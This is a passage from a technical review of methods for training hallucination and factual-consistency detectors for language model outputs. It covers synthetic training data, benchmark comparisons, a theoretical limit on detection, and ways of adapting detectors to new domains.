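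To compare this data with corruption-based data, Gekhman and colleagues trained T5-11B on the entailment dataset ANLI plus 100,000 examples from one method at a time. The examples all used CNN/Daily Mail articles, and half were inconsistent. The test data were human-labelled machine summaries of CNN/Daily Mail and XSum articles. Among the methods, FactEdit blanks out phrases in reference summaries and has a model fill the gaps with its lower-ranked guesses, while DocNLI replaces words and names in summaries and adds reformatted data from other tasks. The table gives AUROC.

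| Data added to ANLI | CNN/Daily Mail articles | XSum articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.811 | 0.850 |
| FactEdit | 0.830 | 0.740 |
| DocNLI | 0.806 | 0.820 |
| FactCC | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Falsesum | 0.878 | 0.754 |
| TrueTeacher | 0.879 | 0.860 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, Falsesum's data worked as well as TrueTeacher's. On XSum, all four corruption-based datasets left the detector worse than training on ANLI alone did, and Falsesum's lowered its score by almost 0.10. Only TrueTeacher's data helped on both. The pattern was nearly the same for the much smaller T5-base, where Falsesum's data lowered the XSum score by 0.125 and TrueTeacher's raised it by 0.040.

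The XSum test was probably easier for TrueTeacher than for the other methods. Gekhman and colleagues treat XSum as a new domain because the training articles came from CNN/Daily Mail. But TrueTeacher's summarizers were trained on XSum, so its training summaries were already in XSum's compressed style. The corruption methods mostly started from CNN/Daily Mail text.

However, style can't be the whole explanation. Relabelling Falsesum's summaries with FLAN-PaLM, without changing the text, raised the detector's average AUROC over five test collections from 0.808 to 0.853, compared with 0.864 for TrueTeacher. Most of that rise probably came on XSum, because the Falsesum detector already did well on CNN/Daily Mail.

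In the reverse experiment, the researchers randomly flipped some of TrueTeacher's labels until they were about as inaccurate as Falsesum's, and the detector still reached 0.855. Natural errors and accurate labels therefore each gave most of the improvement without the other. Random flips may do less harm than Falsesum's actual mistakes, though, because a detector can learn to repeat a regular mistake, such as labeling a harmless rewording as an error.

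Trained on all 1.4 million examples, T5-11B scored 0.878, higher than the 0.849 of FLAN-PaLM itself. But the test summaries came from summarizers of the same era as T5, and TrueTeacher did much worse on summaries by large language models. Repeating the procedure with newer summarizers would require a labelling model that can spot their subtler mistakes.

### Having a strong model write difficult cases

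Some claims are hard to check because the evidence is spread over several sentences. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives an example from an interview about air travel. One speaker says that airlines blame delays on weather and labour problems, and the other answers, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." A summary says that experts disagree with the airlines about both, which is right about labour but wrong about weather. To catch the error, a detector has to split the summary into separate facts and read the two speakers' statements together.

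The researchers had GPT-4 construct training examples of this kind. One method starts from a claim that a person wrote, and works in five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only in combination. If the fact is that Anna is older than Ben, one sentence might give Anna's year of birth and the other Ben's.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
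4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence left out, so that one fact loses its support. A check removes cases where the rest of the text still supports that fact, which happened 53% of the time.
5. A program combines the facts into smaller claims and pairs them with both kinds of document. A claim that doesn't involve the missing fact still counts as supported.

The other method starts from real news articles, because documents written by GPT-4 may differ from the ones a detector will be used on. GPT-4 summarizes each third of an article in one sentence. The program then deletes the sentences of that third one at a time, and GPT-4 judges which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. It also judges the summary against the other two thirds, which may support parts of it in different words.

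Both methods change the evidence and leave the claim unchanged, so the same claim can appear once as supported and once as unsupported. A detector therefore gains little from the claim alone. FactCC's planted errors, by contrast, were often recognizable without the article.

The researchers produced 14,000 examples and added 21,000 from ANLI that earlier entailment models had got wrong. They trained Flan-T5-large (770 million parameters) on all 35,000. For testing, they built LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten datasets in which people judged single claims against documents. The claims come from news summaries, summaries of meetings and interviews, answers from AI search engines, and answers to questions from experts in 32 fields. The researchers left out HaluEval because its errors are not natural. The table gives balanced accuracy (%) averaged over the ten datasets, with the threshold fixed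 at 0.5 and with a threshold tuned for each dataset.

| Detector | Training examples | Threshold 0.5 | Tuned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 381,000 | 62.1 | 71.3 |
| AlignScore | 4.7 million | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| AlignScore's encoder, further trained on the GPT-4 examples | 14,000 more | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| Flan-T5-large, ANLI examples only | 21,000 | 59.9 | 69.1 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5-large, ANLI and GPT-4 examples) | 35,000 | 74.7 | 75.1 |
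| GPT-4, prompted | – | 75.3 | – |

MiniCheck came within a point of GPT-4, and checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Training on the 14,000 GPT-4 examples raised MiniCheck's score by 14.8 points at the fixed threshold of 0.5, but by only 6.0 points with tuned thresholds. The smaller figure is the better estimate of how much the new data improved detection itself. The rest, more than half of the gain, came from scores that fit the fixed threshold better, which a few labelled examples from each dataset could also have achieved. A threshold that works on ten different datasets is still useful to someone who has no labels for a new one.

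MiniCheck also tested simpler prompts that asked GPT-4 directly to write supporting and unsupporting documents, or to insert errors into summary sentences. Detectors trained on these examples did not learn to combine evidence, and the one trained on inserted errors did worse than guessing on held-out examples from the first of the two MiniCheck methods. This supports the more elaborate procedure, but only on MiniCheck's own synthetic test data. The paper does not report how training on the simpler examples affects scores on LLM-AggreFact.

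The elaborate labels are also not very accurate. Three of the researchers judged 80 examples and settled their disagreements by discussion. The automatic labels matched their final judgments for 80% of the examples that started from a claim and 78% of those that started from an article. Each researcher, working alone, had matched them 85% to 88% of the time. Many disputed cases were matters of interpretation, such as whether a passage that mentions a couple living in a town after their wedding supports the claim that they married there.

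### Where small detectors stand on LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact has since gained RAGTruth as an eleventh dataset. The benchmark's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* named Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, from Bespoke Labs, the best model at the time. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists MiniCheck-7B, probably the same model, with an average of 77.4%, compared with 77.6% for Qwen3-32B and 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the original ten datasets, without RAGTruth, MiniCheck-7B averages 76.8%, only about two points more than the first MiniCheck, which has about a ninth as many parameters.

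Reasoning models do not clearly beat the small detectors. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), MiniCheck scored higher than the reasoning model o3-mini on five of 11 datasets, lower on five and the same on one.

The highest figure, an average of 79.5%, comes from a larger system, *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). It asks models from several providers questions about each claim and combines their answers by a fixed rule, which counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it. Its average was higher than any on the leaderboard on 15 November 2026.

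Scores differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. In the *HalluGuard* comparison, MiniCheck-7B scored 88.0% on REVEAL, which contains reasoning steps from answers to general questions, but 59.2% on ExpertQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B were about as weak on ExpertQA, at 60.9% and 60.2%. When such different detectors all score poorly on the same dataset, its labels or evidence may be part of the problem.

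A high score on LLM-AggreFact is also weaker evidence of transfer than it was in 2024. The first MiniCheck used none of the benchmark's labels, so its results tested performance on new sources. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter detector on the benchmark's development data, which come from the same datasets as the test data. It used only examples where GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human label, which excluded about 21% of the data, and did not investigate which of the two was wrong when they disagreed. Hobbs and Hinson also set their rules and thresholds on the development data.

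Broad training coverage has limits, as results on financial claims show. In *FISCAL* (2025), MiniCheck-7B correctly classified 71.7% of one set of financial claims, 69.2% of a second and 58.6% of a third. Its main weakness was low recall, between 39% and 58%.

### Mixing errors from several generators

MiniCheck's errors all come from GPT-4, so a detector trained on them may learn patterns specific to that model. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*. They took 1,000 sound responses from each of three sets of conversations: OpenDialKG, mostly about films, books, sport and music; ReDial, about film recommendations; and SalesBot, in which small talk turns into a service request. Six language models then wrote hallucinated versions of each response.

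The prompts give two kinds of instruction. The first, pattern guidance, describes the kind of error to make and gives an example. One pattern replaces a name with a dissimilar one, turning "Chris Brown sings it" into "LeBron James sings it". Another produces irrelevant content, such as explaining that 3x means "three times" when the user asked about a song title. The third produces replies that add nothing to the conversation. For every response and pattern, a model writes three candidates, scores them for how hallucinated and plausible they are, and keeps the best.

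Style alignment is meant to keep a detector from learning shortcuts, such as that hallucinated responses are longer or more formal than sound ones. A model describes the style of the sound responses batch by batch, for example as short, informal and ending with a question. It then merges the descriptions until a short list remains, which is added to the prompt for generating hallucinated responses.

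The researchers trained the text classifier RoBERTa on each model's errors and tested it on errors from that model and the other five. The table gives the F1 scores on OpenDialKG.

| Model that wrote the training errors | F1 on its own errors | Average F1 on the others' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.977 | 0.651 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.955 | 0.797 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.932 | 0.814 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.895 | 0.896 |
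| Mixtral Large | 0.891 | 0.881 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.870 | 0.841 |

Llama 2 13B's errors were the easiest to detect but the least useful for training. An F1 of 0.651 is no better than flagging every response, which scores 0.667 when half the responses are hallucinated and more when hallucinations are more common. Detectors trained on errors by Mixtral Large and Claude 3 Sonnet were less accurate on errors from those models, but nearly as accurate elsewhere. Easy errors probably make poor training data because they share some superficial cue, which a detector can rely on without learning anything else.

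Differences between the test sets explain part of the gap between 0.651 and 0.881. A detector trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's errors isn't tested on them in the "others" column, and they are among the hardest to detect. But any two detectors in the table share four of their five unseen generators, so the test sets are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Xie and colleagues report no AUROC, so part of the loss may come from the choice of threshold.

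To improve transfer, the researchers mixed errors from two or three models while keeping the amount of training data the same. Averaged over the three sets of conversations, F1 on unseen models rose from 0.846 to 0.878, and its standard deviation across those models fell from 0.095 to 0.065. F1 on errors by the models in the mixture fell slightly, from 0.938 to 0.924.

The average of 0.878 covers five mixtures that performed very differently. Combining the three larger models gave 0.937 on unseen models. Combining the three smaller ones gave 0.841, no better than the average for a single model, and combining the two Llama 2 models gave only 0.819. Again the tests were not equally hard, because the mixture of larger models was tested only on the smaller models' errors. Even so, the mixture of the two Mixtral models reached 0.927, which suggests that which models are combined matters more than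 how many.

Mixing helped most with a kind of error missing from the training data. When the researchers left swapped names out of the OpenDialKG training data, F1 on swapped names fell from 0.858 to 0.451 for detectors trained on one model's errors, but only from 0.829 to 0.762 for detectors trained on mixtures. Mixing did not help on unseen sets of conversations, where F1 was 0.858 with mixtures and 0.867 without.

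The case for style alignment is weaker. Aligned errors were closer to the sound responses on three measures of text distance. But on unseen generators, detectors trained on one model's errors scored 0.846 with alignment and 0.867 without it. Xie and colleagues compare the unaligned 0.867 with the 0.878 from mixtures, a comparison that combines the effects of alignment and mixing. For unseen conversations, their summary table gives 0.824 without alignment, but their detailed results average 0.889, so it is unclear whether alignment helped there.

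Dropping pattern guidance from the training data had a larger effect, lowering F1 by 0.07 to 0.09 when the test errors followed the patterns. But a detector trained on three named kinds of error will naturally do better on test errors of the same kinds.

All the test errors in these experiments were written on request by the same procedure as the training errors. Few generators would claim in an ordinary conversation, for example, that LeBron James sang a Chris Brown song. The experiments therefore show that mixing helps a detector recognize errors planted by unfamiliar models, but not that it helps with natural errors. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not match performance in use, partly because their three error patterns are equally common in their data but not among real errors.

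### Whether variety matters more than volume

More examples of the same kind soon stop helping. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained the text classifier DeBERTa on growing shares of HaluEval's data. With 2,100 examples, the detector learned nothing useful (F1 of 0.01). Most of the improvement came by about 5,000 examples, and using all 21,000 added little. They conclude that 5,000 labeled examples are enough to start a detector in a new domain, but they tested only on held-out HaluEval data.

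Adding more training examples brings similarly small gains. Going from 100,000 to 1.4 million TrueTeacher examples raised the average AUROC from 0.864 to 0.878. AlignScore's encoder had already learned from 4.7 million examples, but the 14,000 GPT-4 examples, which were of a different kind, still improved it.

Gekhman and colleagues also varied the languages of the training examples while keeping their number fixed. They trained two multilingual detectors on entailment data plus 100,000 examples that FLAN-PaLM had labelled. The 100,000 examples were all in English for one detector and split equally between English, French, Spanish and German for the other. Both detectors then judged 3,150 summaries in 45 languages.

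| Added training data | AUROC over all examples | Languages improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.716 | – |
| 100,000 in English | 0.738 | 32 of 45 |
| 25,000 in each of four languages | 0.753 | 35 of 45 |

The four-language mixture gained 0.015 over English alone, about as much as 14 times more data gained in the English experiment. Most of the 45 languages were in neither training set, so much of this gain is on unseen languages. The mixture varied the language but not the generator, because a single summarizer wrote all the training summaries.

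Studies that combine whole datasets are less informative. *Teaching with Lies* (2025) tested a 3-billion-parameter detector on MedHallu, a medical dataset. The detector classified 78.4% of the test answers correctly after training on MedHallu, and 64.4% after training on HaluEval instead. Training on both datasets preserved its performance on both, as expected, but a third dataset would have been needed to show that the combination helps elsewhere. RAGLens transferred well after training on all of RAGTruth, but the mixture of tasks was not the whole reason.

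Combining datasets also changes the base rate of errors. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for marking hallucinated spans across several tasks, compares detectors trained on RAGTruth and on PsiloQA. Those trained on RAGTruth marked too few spans, and those trained on PsiloQA marked too many on question-answering data with fewer errors, as the base rates in their training data would suggest. The researchers recommend including enough examples of rare errors while keeping, or explicitly modelling, the error rate expected in use.

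No published study appears to have varied the number of training sources while holding the total number of examples fixed and testing on natural errors from an unseen source. Existing experiments suggest that, beyond several thousand examples, adding different examples helps more than adding similar ones. They also suggest that a few well-chosen sources can work better than many. On OpenDialKG, for example, the detector trained only on errors written by Claude 3 Sonnet scored 0.896 on unseen models, higher than three of the five detectors trained on mixtures.

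### What theory says about labelled errors

All of these remedies give the detector examples of errors as well as sound text. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved that a detector needs examples of errors in a simplified setting. In that setting, K is the set of true statements, G is the set of statements the generator can produce, and the generator hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The detector has a list of candidate sets of true statements but isn't told which one is K. It receives true statements one at a time, can check whether G contains a given statement, and after each step outputs a guess about whether the generator hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

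With true statements alone, the detector can succeed only if it could also work out which candidate world is the real one. This is impossible for most collections of worlds. A simple case, based on work on language learning by E. Mark Gold in the 1960s, shows why:

- Number the possible statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one world all of them are true. For every number n, there is another world in which only the first n are true.
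- The generator can produce every statement, so it hallucinates in all worlds except the one where everything is true.
- An adversary shows the detector statement 1 again and again. The real world might be the one where only statement 1 is true, so the detector must eventually conclude that the generator hallucinates.
- The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the detector reaches the same conclusion again, then statement 3, and so on without end.
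- The examples now cover every statement, so the real world is the one where everything is true. The detector has been wrong infinitely many times.

The paper illustrates the difficulty with a different collection, in which each world consists of the multiples of some number. The theorem does not depend on this example, which doesn't work because the greatest common divisor of the statements seen so far eventually equals that number and identifies the world.

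If the detector instead sees every possible statement labelled true or false, it can always succeed. In Karbasi and colleagues' method, the detector checks each statement labelled false and reports a hallucination if the generator can produce it. If the generator can produce a false statement, the detector will eventually reach that statement and answer correctly from then on.

This is a good reason to include labelled errors in training, but it has no bearing on transfer. In the proof, the detector never has to judge a false statement before seeing its label. On a new generator, task or domain, it has to judge statements whose labels it has never seen. The theorem is also about whether a generator ever hallucinates, while a user wants to know whether a particular response contains a hallucination. Finally, the theorem doesn't include prompts or source texts, so each statement is simply true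 or false, but in practice the same sentence can be faithful to one article and unsupported by another.

The result gives no reason to prefer natural errors to synthetic ones either, since a planted error with a correct label still counts as a false statement. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can still succeed when some labels are wrong. In samples of real training data, about 11% of the labels from TrueTeacher and about 20% of those from MiniCheck were wrong.

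## Adapting a detector to a new domain

Developers who train a detector on several kinds of error usually do so before they know where it will be used. A user who does know can adjust the detector to the new texts without changing the original training data. Researchers call this domain adaptation, where a new domain can be a new task or generator as well as a new subject. Some methods need only unlabelled texts from the new domain, and others need labels for a few of them.

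### A limit on the error in the new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how badly a classifier can do after a move. Let h be a classifier from some family H, such as all linear probes on one layer of a model. Its error rate in the new domain satisfies

error_new(h) ≤ error_train(h) + ½ · d(train, new) + λ.

The term error_train(h) is the classifier's error rate on texts from the training domain.

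The divergence d uses the classifiers in H to measure how much the training texts differ from the new texts, ignoring labels. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of the training texts and some fraction of the new texts. The largest gap between these two fractions, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½d. This gap lies between 0 and 1, and researchers can estimate it from unlabelled texts.

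The term λ is the smallest sum of errors in the two domains that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is small if one classifier in H does well in both domains.

With a training error of 10%, a ½d of 0.15 and a λ of 0.05, the error in the new domain is at most 30%. It may be much lower, since the bound covers the worst case. The bound becomes useless when the domains are easy to tell apart. For example, Dubanowska and colleagues' logistic regression separated Llama-2-7B's restaurant descriptions perfectly from its other responses. That classifier and one that never flags anything disagree on every restaurant description and on no news summary, so ½d is 1 and the bound allows any error rate.

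Many adaptation methods therefore try to reduce d by finding features in which the two domains look similar. This doesn't help if λ is large. Suppose two datasets contain the same summaries but give opposite labels to 10% of them, roughly as XSumFaith and FRANK do for the summaries they share. Then d is zero, but any classifier is wrong about each disputed summary in one dataset or the other, so λ is at least 0.10. A detector that reproduces one dataset's labels perfectly has a 10% error rate on the other, and changing the features can't lower that rate.

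Alignment can even make λ larger. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves this with a one-dimensional example, roughly as follows. In the training domain, a feature runs from −1 to 0, and the examples above −0.5 are hallucinated. In the new domain, it runs from 1 to 2, and the examples below 1.5 are hallucinated. A classifier that flags everything between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes in either domain. Adding 1 to the training values and subtracting 1 from the new ones aligns the domains, so that both run from 0 to 1. But the hallucinated examples are now above 0.5 in the training domain and below 0.5 in the new one, so a classifier that is always right in the training domain is always wrong in the new one. Something similar may have happened when a neuron-based classifier trained on law ranked Phi-3.5-mini's answers to moral questions largely backwards.

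Alignment can also cause errors when two domains have different base rates of hallucination. If alignment makes their inputs indistinguishable, a detector flags the same share of each. A detector that made no mistakes on RAGTruth would flag 5.6% of the words there. In PsiloQA, 53% of the words are hallucinated, so a detector that still flagged 5.6% would be wrong about at least 47% of the words in PsiloQA. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves more generally that when base rates differ, closer alignment raises a lower limit on the joint error in the two domains.

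Nobody can estimate λ without labels from the new domain. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), successful adaptation therefore often depends entirely on assumptions about things that cannot be observed.

### Aligning hidden states

In *TruthPrInt*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025) present ComnHallu, an alignment method for models that describe images in words. Here a hallucination is an object that the description mentions but the image doesn't contain. The researchers train a small neural network on the activation vector at the token just before each object's name. ComnHallu prepares these vectors in six steps:

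1. Collect labelled vectors from the training domain and unlabelled ones from the new domain.
2. In each domain, subtract the average vector and scale every result to length one.
3. In each domain, find the 64 directions along which the vectors vary most, and make them the columns of a matrix, K_train or K_new.
4. Multiply the matrices to get M = K_newᵀ · K_train. Its entries measure how closely each direction in the new domain matches each direction in the training domain.
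5. Replace every training vector h with hᵀ · K_train and every new vector with hᵀ · K_new · M, so that 64 numbers remain of each.
6. Train the detector on the converted training vectors and run it on the converted new ones.

Before any transfer, the detector flags few objects but is usually right about them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it catches about 20% of hallucinated objects. Since about 10% of the objects in MiniGPT-4's descriptions are hallucinated, roughly 69% of the detector's flags would be correct.

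The researchers trained a detector on MiniGPT-4's descriptions of one image collection and tested it on another model's descriptions of a second collection. Their plots show poor transfer with the original vectors and much better transfer with the aligned ones, but they don't report numbers for the improvement. They also used the detector to make models revise their descriptions. With a detector trained on MiniGPT-4, the share of Llava-1.5's descriptions that contained a hallucinated object fell from 19.6% to 10.3%, so the detector's flags must have been informative about another model. But the comparison doesn't include the same system without alignment, so the contribution of ComnHallu is unknown.

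This result seems to conflict with *CHORD*, in which classifiers moved between models did no better than guessing. One possible reason is that MiniGPT-4, Llava-1.5 and the third model in the main tests all use language models related to Llama, so their activation coordinates may still correspond. Duan and colleagues also report good results for Qwen2-VL, which is not based on Llama. But its vectors differ in length from MiniGPT-4's, and K_newᵀ · K_train requires equal lengths, so the published formula doesn't explain this case.

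ComnHallu needs a batch of unlabelled activations from the new domain. It can remove differences between domains in the average activation and, to some extent, in the main directions of variation. A different base rate of hallucination can still cause trouble, because it changes the average that ComnHallu subtracts. Suppose that, along one direction, sound examples lie at 0 and hallucinated ones at 1. If half the examples are hallucinated, as in ComnHallu's training data, subtracting the average moves the two groups to −0.5 and 0.5. If only 10% of the new examples are hallucinated, the groups move to −0.1 and 0.9. A threshold of 0 is then very close to the sound examples and will produce many more false alarms.

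The directions of greatest variation may also reflect subject or style more than errors, and step 3 would then discard the useful signal. Because ComnHallu uses no new labels, it can't correct for a different labelling rule or detect that a direction's meaning has reversed.

### Comparing a response with altered copies

Some detectors skip training and compute a score from the geometry of a model's activations. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested three such scores. The hidden score is

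(1/m) · log det(H · Hᵀ),

where m is the number of tokens and each row of H is one token's activation vector. It is higher when the vectors spread out over a larger volume, which earlier work had linked to hallucination. Matrix entropy measures how evenly the vectors spread over different directions, and the attention score measures how strongly tokens attend to themselves.

The researchers wrote questions with numeric answers on multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word occurs in a list. They used a template to turn each into a response such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They then introduced several kinds of errors and had Llama-3.1-8B process the text. How well each score detected errors depended heavily on the kind of error. On responses that repeated themselves with contradictory answers, the AUROC was 1.00 for matrix entropy but 0.03 for the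 hidden score, so the hidden score was almost always lower for these responses than for correct ones. On responses that answered a different question from the one asked, the hidden score's AUROC was 0.94. A detector based on the hidden score could therefore go from excellent to worse than chance if the kind of error changed.

Wrong numbers caused another problem. The scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so pooling the subjects brought the AUROC close to guessing. To correct for this, Yeats and colleagues compare each response with altered copies of itself. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the answer, compute the score f for each of the six copies, and take the average μ and standard deviation σ of the results. The normalized score of the response is

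f* = (f − μ) / σ.

For example, suppose a correct multiplication scores 4.6 and its altered copies average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A correct year scores 6.4, and its copies average 7.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Both normalized scores are −2, although the raw scores are far apart. A wrong answer should score about the same as its copies, most of which are also wrong.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting the mildest wrong numbers.

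| Score | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three, raw | All three, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Attention score | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

Removing the differences between subjects can't explain all of this gain. That alone should bring the pooled AUROC to roughly the average of the three subjects' AUROCs, which is 0.63 to 0.68 depending on the score. The normalized scores have much higher AUROCs, which even exceed the raw scores' AUROCs on multiplication alone. Comparing a response with its own copies probably also removes differences between individual questions, such as their length and wording.

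However, the test conditions were favourable. The alterations and the errors both add a whole number to the answer. The researchers tested only one model, on short, uniform sentences, and reported the AUROC of whichever layer worked best on the test data.

The method needs no labels and no collection of texts from the new domain. But someone has to locate the answer in the response and choose suitable alterations, and the model has to process six extra texts. Yeats and colleagues suggest that a second language model could locate the answer. A year is easy to alter, but it is less clear how to alter a three-sentence summary. Normalization also can't help if the model hasn't learned which answer is right, because the original and its copies will look alike. If the model has learned a false fact, the false answer may stand out from its copies as a correct one would.

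### Continuing the conversation

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, use changes in a probe's score instead of its level. They found that a model whose first answer is wrong tends to contradict itself as the conversation continues. One model, for example, named *The Book of Mormon* as a satirical musical about L. Ron Hubbard. When prompted to reflect, it corrected this to *A Very Merry Unauthorized Children's Scientology Pageant*, but in its next reply it went back to *The Book of Mormon*.

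Their method, SpikeScore, works as follows:

1. Train SAPLMA, the small network that judges answers from a model's activations, on labelled answers from one dataset.
2. Have the generator answer a question from the new domain.
3. Send 19 general follow-up prompts, such as "Great! Continue." or "Is there any flaw in this reasoning?", and have the generator reply to each. The prompts become more demanding as the conversation goes on.
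4. Score the original answer and the 19 replies with SAPLMA to get s₁, s₂, …, s₂₀.
5. Compute the largest value of |s₍ₖ₊₁₎ − 2sₖ + s₍ₖ₋₁₎| over all sets of three consecutive scores.
6. Flag the original answer if this value is above a threshold.

Scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 in a row give |0.3 − 1.6 + 0.2| = 1.1, while a steady rise from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6 gives 0. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the result, so it doesn't matter if SAPLMA's scores are all slightly higher by the same amount on a new subject. If the scores fall in a narrower range there, the spikes are smaller and the old threshold may be too high.

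The researchers used six datasets: trivia, common-sense questions, multilingual reading comprehension, conversational questions about a passage (CoQA), competition mathematics and simple word problems. They trained on each dataset in turn, tested on the other five and averaged the five AUROCs. GPT-4o labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The table gives the average over all six training datasets.

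| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy (no training) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| PRISM | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ICR Probe | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| SpikeScore with SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

SpikeScore adds about 0.2 to the AUROC of the probe it uses. SpikeScore's lead over ICR Probe, which tracks how a model's hidden state changes from layer to layer, is about 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B but at most 0.01 for the other two models. Unlike SpikeScore, ICR Probe does not need a longer conversation.

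Most of SpikeScore's transfer seems to come from the conversation rather than from the trained probe, SAPLMA. Replacing SAPLMA with a label-free score of reasoning depth lowered the averages by only 0.03 to 0.05. The choice of prompts had little effect. Across six random selections from the same set, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B varied between 0.729 and 0.742 when the detector went from CoQA to mathematics.

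Deng and colleagues also trained on CoQA and tested on questions from RAGTruth, where SpikeScore reached 0.76 to 0.85. These figures can't be compared with other detectors' RAGTruth results, because the researchers retrieved new passages and had their own four models write the answers.

The researchers also prove that a random hallucinated answer has a higher SpikeScore than a random sound one at least 77.5% of the time if three conditions hold. The average score of hallucinated answers must be more than twice that of sound ones, the standard deviation of their scores must be at most 2.5 times as large, and the standard deviation of the sound answers' scores must be at most 20% of their average. Using labels, the researchers found that a mixture of their own test datasets met these conditions. Without labels, a user can't know whether a new domain meets them.

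SpikeScore's main drawback is that the generator must write 19 extra replies. If each is as long as the original answer, it writes 20 times as much text, and the ratio is probably much higher for a one-word answer. The researchers report no running times. They found that AUROC levels off after 15 to 20 turns and then sometimes falls slightly, because long conversations that began with a sound answer can also go wrong.

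The method needs no labels or sample texts from the new domain, but it needs the generator and its activations. It probably can't find mistakes that the generator keeps repeating, which were the majority for three of the four models in *The Detectability Gap*. It may also miss one wrong date in a long summary, since the model has many correct statements to continue from. Deng and colleagues tested the method only on answers to questions. It also can't handle a changed labelling rule, because instability in a conversation doesn't show whether annotators accept a true detail that the source leaves out.

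### Labelling some of the new texts

Labels from the new domain show how that domain relates to the training data, a relationship the other three methods have to assume. With these labels, a user can move the threshold or train the detector further.

Moving the threshold takes few labels. Suppose the scores of hallucinated and sound examples each follow a bell curve of the same width, and the detector has an AUROC of 0.85. The best threshold then gives a balanced accuracy of 77%. If all scores shift by 1.5 standard deviations in the new domain and the threshold stays the same, balanced accuracy falls to 60%. Placing the threshold halfway between the average scores of ten labelled hallucinated examples and ten labelled sound ones brings balanced accuracy back to about 76% on average. But when hallucinations are rare, finding ten of them requires checking many examples.

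The worse the old threshold fits, the more a new one helps. On LLM-AggreFact, for example, tuned thresholds helped SummaC-Conv a lot but MiniCheck hardly at all.

Further training can also restore a lost ranking, but it needs more labels. A common approach is to train on both sets and minimize

α · error_new(h) + (1 − α) · error_train(h),

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Giving the old data too much weight carries over their errors and labelling rule. Giving a small new set too much weight makes the detector depend on the accidents of which examples it contains, the high variance that *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) warns of. Ben-David and colleagues derived a bound for the best choice of weight, and it is always at least as tight as the bounds for using only the new labels or for weighting the two errors equally.

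There seem to be few published measurements of how much a given number of labels improves a transferred hallucination detector. In the closest experiment, Deng and colleagues trained SAPLMA and SpikeScore on between 10 and 1,000 labelled answers and tested them on the same dataset. SpikeScore came close to its best AUROC with a small fraction of the labels, while SAPLMA needed far more. They published the results only as curves, and neither detector had first been trained on another domain.

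In *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) give figures on a related question, how much human labels add to labels a model can produce by itself. They had Llama-3.1-8B check each statement step by step and state its confidence that the statement was true. For each subject or generator, they trained one probe on the activations from this check, using the stated confidence as the label, and a second probe of the same kind on the true labels. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. The number of training statements is calculated from the size of each dataset.

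| Dataset | Training statements per probe, on average | Model's confidence as label | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False (simple facts) | about 720 | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| HaluEval2 (ChatGPT's answers) | about 610 | 70.6 | 76.7 |
| HELM (continuations of Wikipedia articles) | about 480 | 68.4 | 77.8 |

Several hundred true labels added less than one point on simple facts, which the model already judged well, and six to nine points on text written by language models. Someone without labels could therefore retrain a probe on the model's confidence in each new domain, but the probe would also learn the model's mistakes.

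Simple uses of new labels seem hard to improve on when detecting objects in images. Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026), in *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat*, labelled 1% to 10% of the images in a new domain and added them to the training of object detectors that were already adapting to unlabelled images. Average precision rose by 1.7 to 18.3 points. Ten other, more elaborate ways of using the same labels gave only limited further gains, which depended on the adaptation method. The result may not hold for text, but ordinary training on the new labels is a sensible first attempt for a hallucination detector.

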